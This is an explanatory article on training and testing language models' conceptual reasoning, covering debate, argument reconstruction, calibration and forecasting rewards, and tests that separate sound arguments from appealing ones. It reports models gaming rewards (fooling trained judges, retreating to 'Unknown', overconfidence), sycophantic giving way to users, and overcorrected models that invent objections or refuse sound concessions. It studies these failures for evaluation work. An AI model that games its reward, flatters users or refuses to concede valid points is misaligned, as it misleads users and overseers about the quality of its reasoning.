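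The guarantee that honest provers can win applies only to stable arguments, whose conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities assigned to their steps. A chain of 100 independent steps that must all hold is unstable. If each step is 99.9 per cent likely to be true, the conclusion is about 90 per cent likely, but at 99 per cent per step it is only 37 per cent likely. Several independent pieces of evidence for the same conclusion can make an argument stable. No one knows how many important truths have stable arguments.

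Philosophical arguments may often fail this test. Many are chains in which every premise is necessary. A philosopher can instead offer several thought experiments against utilitarianism, but these may all rely on the same intuition, such as that nobody should use one person merely to benefit others. If that intuition is mistaken, all of the thought experiments fail.

### Debate without an answer key

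All the experiments described here used questions with known answers. Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether the benefits extend to subjects where nobody can verify the answer. The training doesn't require known answers, but without them a developer training a model on ethics couldn't calculate the judge's accuracy. If Bob started to win every debate, the developer couldn't tell whether he was fooling the judge or had found real faults.

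Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that a stronger model that takes no part in training could serve as a substitute for the truth. It could catch tricks that work only on the training judge. But Liu and colleagues found in experiments with model judges that some tricks also work on stronger judges, and a philosophical error common in both models' training data might fool them both.

The positions and critiques in LMCA already resemble short debates. As another check on how well the judge assesses objections, experts could rate a sample of Bob's critiques during training and compare their ratings with the judge's. Alice's reply might also help the judge, since Cooper and colleagues argue that context makes objections easier to assess.

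Deciding who should win would be harder in philosophy than in mathematics, where Alice's answer is right or wrong and Bob's quibbles over wording rarely won him a majority of votes. Almost every interesting philosophical position faces reasonable objections and uses words that someone could call ambiguous. If Alice loses whenever Bob raises a fair point, she may learn to qualify her claims until they have almost no content. To prevent this, the judge would also have to reward her for the substance of her position, which LMCA's ratings of critiques do not measure.

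## Training on checkable parts of reasoning

Developers can train a model on the parts of reasoning that they can check, and hope that it gets better at the rest too. Unlike a trained judge or a debate, this doesn't require somebody to decide how good a whole argument is. For example, a logic program can check whether utilitarianism follows from certain premises, even though nobody can prove that utilitarianism is true. Researchers can also compare a model's stated confidence with how often it is right, and its forecasts with what later happens.

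These skills are closer to philosophy than competition mathematics is, since philosophers also have to find hidden premises and decide how sure to be. But the evidence on transfer from mathematics and code is mixed, so training these skills may not improve conceptual reasoning.

### Reconstructing arguments

Reconstructing an argument means listing its premises, including unstated ones, and showing how they lead to the conclusion. In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) built a system called GAAR that does this automatically, and trained other models on its output.

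GAAR uses a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a solver, which is a program that tests whether some logical formulas imply another. Claude looks for fallacies, lists the premises and conclusion, and translates them into formulas. The solver checks that the argument is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are, and deletes premises that no proof needs. Claude then translates the formulas back into English and judges whether the result is accurate, complete and free of unnecessary premises. If either check fails, Claude tries again with feedback on the fault. (Arguments with a formal fallacy skip the solver, because a faithful reconstruction of them should be invalid.)

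In one example, the author argues that we should allow abortion because we allow contraception, and both prevent a potential human being from developing. Claude's first reconstruction relied on a principle about all practices that prevent this. The solver confirmed that the conclusion followed and removed an unused premise about the morning-after pill. Claude then rejected the reconstruction, partly because the principle would also cover celibacy, which the author clearly didn't have in mind. The second attempt mentioned only contraception and abortion, and passed both checks.

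Models are less reliable without the solver. When simply asked for reconstructions at its highest thinking setting, GPT-5.2 produced valid ones 81 per cent of the time. A model judge found its reconstructions almost as faithful to the original arguments as GAAR's. The judge agreed with a human expert in 89 per cent of the comparisons where it picked a winner.

Ryu and colleagues ran GAAR on 2,850 arguments from debating handbooks, a newspaper column and other sources. Language models had written about half of the arguments. The reconstructions had eight premises on average, and about 41 per cent of premises were unstated in the original. They then trained two Qwen3 models to imitate the reconstructions, so the solver screened the examples but didn't supply a reward during training.

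Next, they trained each model on seven tasks that involve reasoning about arguments, and compared it with a model trained on the task alone. The scores, which run from 0 to 100, are accuracy for four tasks and F1, another measure of correct classification, for the other three.

| Task | 4-billion-parameter model, without and with reconstruction | 8-billion-parameter model, without and with reconstruction |
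|---|---|---|
| Choose the better of two arguments (Webis) | 39.4 → 41.0 | 35.0 → 37.8 |
| Choose the better of two arguments (UKP) | 92.4 → 92.8 | 92.5 → 92.9 |
| Predict whether a rebuttal changes the author's mind | 53.8 → 56.0 | 53.3 → 56.7 |
| Decide whether a conclusion adds anything to its premises | 52.0 → 52.5 | 53.1 → 53.4 |
| Identify an argument's unstated assumption | 86.5 → 90.8 | 91.7 → 92.6 |
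| Judge answers about US civil procedure | 47.2 → 58.5 | 54.7 → 62.9 |
| Answer logic questions from admission exams | 74.1 → 79.0 | 84.5 → 85.4 |

Every score rose, by an average of 3.6 points for the smaller model and 2.4 for the larger. Training on the same arguments without their reconstructions raised the smaller model's average by 1.2 points and lowered the larger model's by 1.4, so extra reading doesn't explain the gains. But much of the gain came from the legal task, where two older and simpler reconstruction datasets produced most of the same improvement.

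In a second experiment, Ryu and colleagues tested transfer more directly. They took two models that could already follow instructions and trained them on reconstruction, with no practice on the seven tasks. Scores rose in 11 of 14 comparisons. The largest rise was on the Webis task, from 22.4 to 33.8. One model's legal score fell from 65.4 to 61.8.

None of the tasks uses expert ratings of philosophical arguments, so transfer to conceptual reasoning remains unmeasured. Choosing the better of two arguments comes closest. Predicting whether a rebuttal changes someone's mind partly tests persuasiveness, so a model could improve at it without getting better at recognising sound arguments.

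The solver also can't check whether the premises are true, and almost any argument becomes valid with the right extra premise. "My neighbour's dog bit me, so all dogs are vicious" is a fallacy, but it becomes valid with the added premise "If my neighbour's dog bit me, all dogs are vicious." GAAR adds such premises to fit generalisations and analogies into deductive form. Strong and weak generalisations then both pass, because the difference between them is whether the added premise is plausible.

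The faulty critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument would also pass. It says that the first premise contains an "ought", and that an argument with an "ought" in its premises doesn't derive one purely from what is. The critique's conclusion follows from these claims, but the first claim is false. Reconstruction could still help a judge, because a false claim is easier to notice on its own line. Researchers could test whether it does by comparing a model's ratings on LMCA before and after this training.

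### Rewards for argument maps

Gregor Betz, a philosopher and co-author of the reconstruction study, had already used such checks as rewards. In *Argunauts Training Phase III* (2025), he describes training a small Llama model on 14 tasks in argument analysis. In some tasks, the model marks the claims in a text or draws a map of which claims support or attack others. In others, it writes out premises and conclusions, with or without logical formulas.

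About 40 programmed checks grade the answers. Some test form, such as whether a map follows the rules of Argdown, a markup language for arguments. Others test whether formulas are valid or whether two analyses of the same text agree. For example, if the model marks one sentence as supporting another, its map must show the same relation. Agreement is harder to fake than correct formatting, but two analyses can agree and still both misread the text. Betz acknowledges that relying on formal checks increases the risk of reward hacking.

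The checks also produce specific error messages, which Betz uses to teach the model from its mistakes. Suppose a model multiplies 8 by 7 and answers 65 instead of 56. The method creates one training example in which 56 is the better answer and another that asks the model to mix up the digits, in which 65 is the better answer. The second example shows the model what was wrong with its answer. This can help even when the model never gets a task right.

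The model learned some skills it had completely lacked, including logical reconstruction, which it began to do after about 20 rounds of training. It failed to learn harder combinations, such as marking up a text and giving a matching logical analysis.

The model did well on the exercises, but Betz concludes from a conversation with it that better test scores don't translate directly into better chats. He gave it a passage arguing that school uniforms reduce crime, and it replied that the passage contained no argument. After some prompting, it listed three premises about bullying and belonging, followed by the conclusion that uniforms deter crime. When Betz asked how the premises justified the conclusion, the model defended the inference instead of noticing the gap. He suspects that the model needs a final stage of ordinary instruction training. One conversation is weak evidence, but the model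 only had to use the skill it was trained on, without the exercise format.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Even a good philosophical argument rarely settles a question, so a reasoner has to judge how much confidence it justifies. All-or-nothing grading doesn't teach this, because a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore have the model state its confidence q, from 0 to 1, after each answer. The reward is

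reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model earns a point for being right and loses the squared gap between its confidence and the result.

Suppose an answer has a 30 per cent chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.27 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
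| 0.1 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.05 |

The honest report earns the most. To see that this always holds, let p be the chance of being right. The average reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p and reduces the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Its average reward is then p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be correct. The model therefore has no reason to choose a worse answer just because its confidence in that answer would be easier to judge.

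Some other ways of scoring confidence do give the model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose. A common alternative to the squared gap is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. An answer with an even chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would then earn an average of 0.5 for correctness and −0.69 for confidence, or −0.19 in total, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

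Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with their reward and compared it with one rewarded only for correct answers. They trained one pair of models on mathematics and another on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs from HotpotQA to create uncertainty. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right, after grouping answers by confidence.

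| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy, ordinary and new reward | Calibration error before training | After ordinary reward | After new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0%, 62.1% | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Other subjects | 53.9%, 56.2% | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 72.9%, 72.7% | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Other subjects | 52.5%, 50.9% | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.25 |

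The new reward greatly improved calibration with little change in accuracy. The improvement partly carried over to other subjects, where the ordinary reward made calibration slightly worse. Telling the model trained with the ordinary reward to analyse its uncertainty hardly helped, lowering its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34.

A model can have low calibration error without being able to tell which of its answers are right. If it is right 62 per cent of the time, it can have no calibration error by stating 62 per cent confidence in every answer. The average squared gap between its confidence and its correctness would then be 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.24. The trained model's was 0.21 on HotpotQA. Given one right and one wrong answer, the trained model was more confident in the right one about 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It had learned to tell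 right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but less than the fall in calibration error suggests. Outside its training subject, it could also be confident in several answers that contradicted each other.

The "other subjects" were trivia, science, mathematics and common-sense questions, all with known answers. Nobody can calculate the same error for questions about utilitarianism. A developer could let c represent a judge's approval instead of correctness, but the model would then learn to predict whether the judge would approve. If the judge overrated a certain kind of argument, the model would be rewarded for being confident in it.

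A single confidence figure also doesn't show which step of an argument is doubtful. *RL-ARC* (2026) partly addresses this by using the confidence the model states during its reasoning as well as at the end.

### Forecasting events

Forecasting, like conceptual reasoning, requires weighing incomplete and conflicting evidence without being able to look up the answer. But researchers can eventually check a forecast against what happened. With a model, they can do this immediately by asking about events that have already happened but came after its training data ends.

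In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,183 questions, such as who would become a country's next prime minister. They trained OpenForecaster, a version of Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, on these and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

Much of the work went into keeping the model from seeing the answers. Search engines can reveal them even with a date limit, because publishers update old articles and later events affect the rankings. The researchers therefore used a fixed archive and gave the model only articles published at least a month before the answer became known. They trained on events up to April 2025, when Qwen3 came out, and tested on events from May to August, using different news outlets. They also had to clean the questions, since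 over 40 per cent of those selected contained the answer. Training on uncleaned questions made the model worse at forecasting, possibly because it learned to look for the answer in the question.

OpenForecaster answered 33 per cent of the 302 test questions correctly, without being given answer options. It had a better combined score for accuracy and calibration than GPT-OSS-120B, a model about 15 times its size, although some larger models gave more correct answers.

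Chandak and colleagues also found that, with only the reward Damani and colleagues had proposed, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40 per cent of the time. This is probably because an answer with a 10 per cent chance of being right, given with 10 per cent confidence, earns an average of only 0.1², or 0.01, while "Unknown" with zero confidence earns 0. Adding a second point for correctness, which raises that average to 0.11, reduced the share of "Unknown" answers to about 4 per cent. Accuracy improved and calibration was as good as before. The exact reward therefore affects whether a model learns to propose uncertain ideas on hard questions or to give up.

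In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, to search for its own evidence. It trained on 1,028 events from Polymarket, a betting site, and forecast most of them at several dates before the outcome was known. All the events ended after the model's release in July 2025, and its search tool returned only articles available by the date of each forecast. The test covered 230 events from March to May 2026. The Brier score in the table adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all possible outcomes, so a lower score is better.

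| Forecaster | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities for every outcome | 22.9% | 0.771 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, original | 41.6% | 0.731 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, OpenForecaster's training method | 42.8% | 0.765 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, AlphaBet with one date per event | 47.2% | 0.668 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, AlphaBet with several dates | 50.5% | 0.626 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking setting | 50.0% | 0.624 |

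The trained model forecast about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.6, but no model beat the crowd. On a geometric average, the crowd gave the actual outcome about 1.5 times as much probability as the trained model did and 2.1 times as much as the original model did.

To find out what the model had learned, Ye and colleagues swapped the evidence between models. When the same model read articles found by the trained model instead of the original, its Brier score improved by only 0.011 to 0.016. When both models read the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better. Most of the improvement therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities, the part most relevant to conceptual reasoning. But the trained model also scored 0.035 better when neither model had any articles, so more than half of the 0.06 advantage may reflect better general habits, such as less overconfidence, rather than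 better reading of the evidence.

### How the training algorithm can distort confidence

Even a reward that favours honest confidence can fail if the training algorithm changes it. GRPO usually divides each answer's advantage by the spread of rewards in its group, and Ye and colleagues show that this can make a model's probabilities less honest.

Suppose an event is 70 per cent likely and the model's forecasts vary slightly around 70 per cent. Because the score uses squared errors, it varies about 2.3 times as much when the event fails to happen as when it happens. Dividing by the spread therefore makes the failures count for less. With many forecasts in each group, the training initially pushes the model towards

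(0.7 × 2.33) / (0.7 × 2.33 + 0.3) = 0.84

or 84 per cent instead of 70. In the experiments, models trained with this division became overconfident, while their accuracy stayed much the same. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Both forecasting teams left the division out of their final method.

### Limits of transfer from forecasting

OpenForecaster's training improved its calibration on three tests outside forecasting, which cover obscure facts, graduate-level science and a range of academic subjects. This is evidence that a model that learns to state its confidence honestly in one area can carry that over to others, though all three tests have answer keys. Neither team tested its models on conceptual questions.

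Some skills didn't transfer even within forecasting. Training Qwen3 only on open-ended questions did not improve its forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, and training it only on yes-or-no questions barely helped with open-ended ones. When Ye and colleagues applied OpenForecaster's method to GLM-4.5-Air, the model searched and read less, dropping from 12.4 tool calls per forecast to 8.3. The method supplies articles during training, so the model had no practice at finding them.

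Training on forecasting also rewards the outcome regardless of the quality of the reasoning. One of Chandak and colleagues' questions asked who would give Harvard a week to hand over records about its exchange visitors. During training, the model switched from a wrong answer to the right one, Marco Rubio, after noticing that the question concerned the Secretary of State. But it also claimed that Rubio had held that post in 2024, though he took office in January 2025. The model stated a confidence of 0.7 and received a calibration score of 0.91, which the mistake about the date did not lower.

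Grading the reasoning as well would again require a judge. Chandak and colleagues left out long written forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them. News questions are also unlikely to exercise some philosophical skills, such as noticing that two people mean different things by "freedom", because a forecaster can often do well by using past frequencies and recent reports.

### Consistency as a reward

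Consistency is another part of reasoning that a program can check, and unlike calibration, it can be checked without knowing the correct answers. Chandak and colleagues measured whether forecasting practice improved consistency, which they didn't reward, on questions about events up to 2028. Their detailed results show average violations falling by 15 per cent on one measure and 4 per cent on another, although the paper's main text gives 44 and 19 per cent. Violations of one basic rule, that the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1, rose by 46 and 37 per cent on the two measures.

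A developer could reward consistency directly by applying constraints like ACCoRD's to ethical or philosophical claims. The simplest rules would be easy to exploit. A model that gave every claim a probability of 50 per cent would satisfy the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 100 per cent, and the rule that two claims together can't be more likely than either alone. It would break rules about conditional probabilities, since two independent claims that are each 50 per cent likely are only 25 per cent likely to both be true.

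Stricter rules still wouldn't reward accuracy. In the earlier example about machine consciousness, the model gave one claim a probability of 30 per cent, but gave 35 per cent to that claim and another both being true. It can remove the contradiction by raising the first figure or lowering the second, and the reward is the same either way. If the first figure was about right and the model raises it, training has made the model more consistent but less accurate. Questions with known answers would reveal this mistake, but the constraints are most useful for questions without known answers.

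## Testing whether a gain is in soundness or in appeal

After a developer trains a model to argue better, human or model judges will usually rate its arguments more highly. Sounder arguments would raise the ratings, but so would flattery, smoother prose or a trick that works on the judge. To tell these apart, the developer can change one thing at a time, such as the argument's supposed author or its wording, and see whether the ratings change.

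### More approval without more right answers

Suppose a model answers the same 100 questions before and after training. The developer knows the right answers, but the raters who approve or reject the model's answers do not.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 60 |
| Approved answers | 66 | 80 |
| Correct answers approved | 50 of 60 (83%) | 54 of 60 (90%) |
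| Wrong answers approved | 16 of 40 (40%) | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Approved answers that are correct | 76% | 68% |

Approval rose by 14 points, but the model was right no more often than before. Ten of the 14 extra approvals went to wrong answers, so false approval rose from 40 to 65 per cent. Approval also became a less reliable sign that an answer was correct, but a developer who looked only at the second row would have called the training a success.

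With only 40 wrong answers in each set, the 25-point rise in false approval has a margin of error of about 21 points, if we treat the two sets of verdicts as independent. With 400 in each set, the margin would be about 7 points. The developer should also check the questions that the model got wrong both times, as Wen and colleagues did.

This calculation needs an answer key, which conceptual questions don't have. The tests below rely less on one.

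### Seven tests

The developer should run each test on the model before and after training. It also helps to test a control model that has had a similar amount of training on something else, because any training can change a model's behaviour.

| Test | Held fixed | Varied | Result that counts against the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The argument and the request to assess it | Whether the user, a stranger or the user's opponent wrote it | The verdict depends more on the author than before |
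| Pushback | The model's first answer, and the objection's length and tone | Whether the objection has merit | The model gives way more often to empty objections, or less often to good ones |
| Planted flaw | The topic and the fluency of the text | Whether the argument contains a known flaw | The model misses more flaws, or readers miss more flaws in the model's writing |
| Rewriting | The premises and inferences | The wording | The trained model's advantage disappears when the wording is the same |
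| Raters | The answers | The raters' time and expertise | Hurried raters approve more answers, but experts don't |
| Fresh judges | The answers and the grading instructions | The judge | Scores rise only with the judge used in training |
| Unrelated reasoning | The questions and the test settings | Whether the model has had the training | Scores fall by more than the control model's |

### Changing the author

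Sharma and colleagues used an early version of the attribution test. They asked a model to comment on an argument, then asked again with an added remark, such as that the user had or had not written it. They used GPT-4 to judge whether each new comment was more positive than the original. They measured sycophancy by how much more often it was when the remark suggested that the user favoured the argument than when it suggested the opposite.

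*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) describes a version of this test for personal opinions and actions. The model first judges a post as if an unspecified person had written it. It does this five times with differently worded instructions, and the majority verdict counts as its independent judgement. The researchers then send the same post as an ordinary message from the user and check whether the model takes a different stance. They compare stances rather than tone, so a kinder reply with the same verdict doesn't count as sycophancy. GPT-4.1 labelled the stances, and three experts labelled 140 examples to check its labels.

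*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang et al., 2025) found that opinions phrased as "I believe" produced much more sycophancy than those phrased as "They believe", while the user's claimed expertise made no difference. A developer who tested only opinions attributed to other people would therefore underestimate sycophancy.

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found that models were more likely to endorse a counterargument when a user gave it as a reply than when the models were asked to evaluate both arguments side by side. A model could therefore do well on benchmarks such as LMCA, which ask it to act as a judge, and still give way in conversation.

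A model can also please the user without agreeing with them. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) distinguishes agreement from "perspective sycophancy", or excessively mirroring the user's viewpoint. For example, an essay on a political question could reject the user's conclusion but discuss only the considerations the user cares about. The study measured perspective sycophancy by asking participants to compare answers a model wrote with and without access to their earlier interactions, and to rate how closely each answer reflected their own perspective.

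A user's opinion can be evidence, so a model is sometimes right to take it into account. Batista and Griffiths cite work by Atwell and colleagues that compares how much a model changes its mind with how much probability theory says it should. Suppose a model thinks an argument has a 40 per cent chance of being sound, and that the user is twice as likely to endorse a sound argument as an unsound one. If the user endorses it, the odds that it is sound should rise from 2:3 to 4:3, a probability of 57 per cent. A model that now says 85 per cent has moved further than its own estimates justify. This check requires no answer key, although the model could also be flattering the user when it estimates their reliability.

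### Objections with and without merit

A good reasoner accepts good objections and resists bad ones. Many pushback tests measure only resistance to bad objections, because they use challenges such as "Are you sure?" that contain no argument. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of relationship advice, cites earlier research which found that such simple follow-ups could make models change 46 per cent of their answers and reduce overall performance by 17 per cent. In the tests by Sharma and colleagues, Claude 1.3, a 2023 model, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

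*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) points out that most studies report only how often a model changes its answer. SycEval's results show why this can mislead. Batista and Griffiths report that SycEval found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2 per cent of cases, but the model changed a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7 per cent of cases. In the other 43.5 per cent, it changed towards the right answer. Some of those changes may also have been attempts to please, but they did not make the answers worse.

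LMCA could supply objections of known quality for arguments that have no answer key. The developer would ask how confident the model is in a position, present one of the rated critiques as the user's objection, and ask again. Multiplying the experts' ratings of a critique's centrality and strength gives the share of confidence that a convinced reader should lose, which the developer can compare with the share the model loses. If training makes the model lose more confidence over critiques with a product near 0, it has made the model more easily swayed by objections that should barely matter.

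The good and bad objections in a test need to be similar in length, detail and tone. Kim and Khashabi found that models were more likely to accept a user's rebuttal when it included detailed reasoning, even if that reasoning led to a wrong conclusion, and that casual feedback swayed them more than formal criticism. If all the good objections were long and all the bad ones short, a model that accepted objections because they were long would appear to have good judgement.

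The developer should also record whether the model keeps its answer, changes it or replaces it with a vague one. *Sweet Talkers* describes a measure called judgement consistency that accounts for cautious and neutral replies. Otherwise, a model could appear consistent by telling everyone that both sides have good points.

A harder version of the test starts after the model has given in. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* describes a test in which newer models took over real conversations that older models had sometimes handled badly. A model reads the earlier replies as its own and tries to stay consistent with them, which makes it harder to change course. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 and 36 per cent for Opus 4.1. A developer could use the same method to see whether a model withdraws an unjustified concession,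 although these figures don't measure sycophancy.

### Planting a flaw

The tester plants a flaw by taking an argument that experts consider sound and changing one step, leaving the rest as similar as possible. For example, the tester could change the sound critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument so that it places the hidden "ought" in the first premise instead of the second. The altered critique would be just as confident and fluent, but wrong. The tester knows where the mistake is without having to know whether anyone can derive an "ought" from an "is".

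The model should assess each version in a separate conversation. Its score should be how often it reports the planted flaw in the altered version minus how often it makes the same complaint about the original. The subtraction is needed because a model that finds fault with everything would catch every planted flaw.

A second version tests the model's writing. The developer asks the model, both before and after training, to present the flawed argument as convincingly as possible without adding or removing any premises. Readers then look for the mistake. If they find it less often in the trained model's version, training has made the model better at making a bad argument look good, though this doesn't prove that it would do so unprompted.

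Both tests cover only flaws that someone thought to plant. They are likely to include familiar errors, such as a contradiction or a change in a word's meaning, and to miss subtler ones, such as leaving out the standard reply to an objection. A tester can plant such an omission by deleting the reply from a complete essay, but only if they know the debate well.

### Swapping the wording

In earlier tests, researchers reworded critiques to find out whether a trained judge relied on style. A developer can use the same technique to find out whether a model has learned to argue better or only to write better. A separate model rewrites the old model's arguments in the new model's style, and the new model's arguments in the old style. Experts then rate all four combinations without knowing which is which. The results might look like this, on a scale from 0 to 1:

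| | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Old model's arguments | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| New model's arguments | 0.52 | 0.64 |

An ordinary comparison would show a rise from 0.50 to 0.64. In the table, the new wording adds 0.12 to either model's arguments, while the new arguments add only 0.02, so about six-sevenths of the improvement comes from the wording.

Better wording can still be useful because clarity helps readers find mistakes. The developer can check whether the new wording does this by planting flaws in the arguments used in the test. If readers find more of the flaws with the new wording than with the old, it has made the arguments easier to evaluate. If they find fewer but rate the arguments higher, the new wording has made the arguments more appealing and harder to check.

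The main practical difficulty is keeping the content the same. A rewrite may drop a qualification that the argument needs, or fill a gap in the original. Someone should therefore compare the premises and inferences in a sample of the rewrites with those in the originals.

### Changing the raters and the judges

Comparing ratings from hurried raters and experts tests whether an improvement holds up under closer reading. Both groups should rate the same answers without knowing which model wrote them. If approval rises among people with three minutes per answer but not among experts with half an hour, the training has probably taught the model to write answers that seem good on a quick read.

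A developer with few experts can ask the same raters to judge each answer quickly and then again after studying it. Suppose they first approve 66 of the old model's answers and 80 of the new model's, but later withdraw 10 approvals from the old model and 24 from the new one. Each model is left with 56 approved answers, so the apparent gain has disappeared. But more time won't help raters who lack the necessary knowledge.

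Models trained with a model judge should likewise be tested with fresh judges, meaning ones that had no part in training, choosing which checkpoint to keep or adjusting the training method. Using a judge for any of these lets the developer select for whatever that judge happens to score highly. It is safest to use judges from several developers. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an online critique of Anthropic's methods, objects that the graders came largely from the same model family as the model they tested, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

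A higher score from fresh judges is weaker evidence of soundness than one from experts, because Liu and colleagues' models learned tricks that fooled a judge not used in their training. The test is therefore more informative when the training judge's scores rise and the fresh judges' scores don't. When both rise, the developer should have people read some of the highest-scoring answers.

### Using LMCA to look for side effects

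Training for one purpose can damage reasoning elsewhere, so the last test uses tasks unrelated to the training. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* shows how to use LMCA for this. The researchers trained four open models to prefer modest, reliable gains to risky bets with their own resources, in the hope that an AI with bad aims would accept a deal with people instead of rebelling.

The researchers described this character in twelve ways and trained a separate version of each model on each description. They also trained three control versions: one that liked risk, one that was indifferent to it, and one that ran a mineral museum in a small town. They had the two Gemma models rate 747 human-written critiques and measured how far the ratings were from a human expert's. Lower error is better, and the brackets give 95 per cent intervals.

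| Version | Error, Gemma 4 12B | Error, Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.355 (0.339–0.372) | 0.318 (0.301–0.335) |
| Twelve risk-averse versions | 0.341 to 0.357 | 0.310 to 0.324 |
| Risk-seeking control | 0.352 | 0.314 |
| Risk-neutral control | 0.346 | 0.319 |
| Museum-keeper control | 0.378 (0.361–0.396) | 0.347 (0.329–0.365) |

All 24 risk-averse versions stayed within the original model's interval, so the training did not measurably harm their judgement of arguments. Only the museum keeper did worse, which shows that the test can detect a change. Its description included being meticulous and honest about mistakes, so traits that sound good for reasoning don't guarantee better judgement.

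The test could have missed smaller changes. The original models' intervals extend about 0.017 on either side, or around 5 per cent of the error. Every version rated the same critiques, so comparing the errors critique by critique would probably have been more sensitive. The test also left out model-written critiques, which the untrained Qwen judge had overrated most, so it is a better check for general damage than for a new tendency to overrate fluent prose.

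The two Qwen models are missing from the table because of a technical problem. Most of the larger model's answers reached the length limit before it had finished reasoning. A developer should watch for this in any retest, because a model that learns to write longer answers could seem to reason worse only because it runs out of space.

Other tests showed two changes that LMCA did not and that accuracy scores alone would not have revealed. Average accuracy on MMLU-Redux, a general knowledge test, stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the original for every model. But all four models became more likely to prefer immediate rewards, which was the largest consistent side effect. On DTBench, the smaller Qwen agreed with evidential decision theory on 63 per cent of the attitude questions before training and on 48 to 57 per cent afterwards.

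### Training a model to disagree too much

Penalising sycophancy can produce a model that disagrees needlessly. It might invent objections to a sound argument, or refuse to concede when a user has found a real mistake. It would still score very well on many sycophancy tests, because they include only cases where the user is wrong.

The risk-aversion study provides another example of this measurement problem. In its main test, one version of Gemma 4 31B chose the intended option about 14 per cent of the time near the start of training and over 90 per cent by the end. But that test always offered a choice between sensible caution and excessive risk, so it could not detect excessive caution. In another test, the model decided how much of a budget to put into a favourable gamble. The right amount for the intended level of caution ranged from 8 to 69 per cent of the budget. The trained model put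 in nothing every time and typically answered without calculating.

Pushback tests need both good and empty objections for the same reason. Suppose training reduces the rate at which a model gives way from 30 to 10 per cent for empty objections and from 80 to 40 per cent for good ones. The model has become more stubborn, and its answers depend less on the quality of the objection, with the gap between the two rates down from 50 to 30 points. But on a test with equal numbers of each, the overall rate of changed answers would fall from 55 to 25 per cent, which looks like a large reduction in sycophancy.

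Sharma and colleagues tested factual questions with prompts in which the user tentatively suggested the right answer, doubted it, or suggested a wrong one. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy by up to 27 per cent, even though the user added "but I'm really not sure". An overcorrected model would instead become less accurate when the user suggested the right answer.

The attribution test can also detect overcorrection. If a model rates an argument at 0.6 when it is attributed to a stranger and 0.45 when it is attributed to the user, the model is being unfair to the user. The developer should report the direction of the difference as well as its size. Averaging over many arguments could hide both biases, because flattery in some cases would cancel out harshness in others.

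Contradicting people isn't a reliable cure for sycophancy. In the number-rule experiment by Batista and Griffiths, people found the rule about half as often when a chatbot contradicted their guesses as when they saw random examples. The random examples did not depend on what the person believed, and a developer should look for the same independence in a model's verdicts.

### What developers test before release

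*R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), a fact-checking note on a personal website, states that OpenAI has reported substantial improvements in GPT-5 and published its evaluations since withdrawing its sycophantic GPT-4o update. It also states that three Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85 per cent lower on sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1 in Anthropic's Petri tests. These percentages do not show how sycophantic Claude Opus 4.1 was. An 80 per cent reduction could mean a fall from 50 sycophantic answers in 100 to 10, or from 5 to 1.

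Developers publish more recent results in system cards, which describe a model's tests at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports markedly less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more "wet blanket" responses, meaning those with an excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising tone. Measuring both is a sensible precaution against overcorrection. However, tone does not show whether a model's judgement is sound, since a model can be right in a discouraging reply or reject a sound argument cheerfully.

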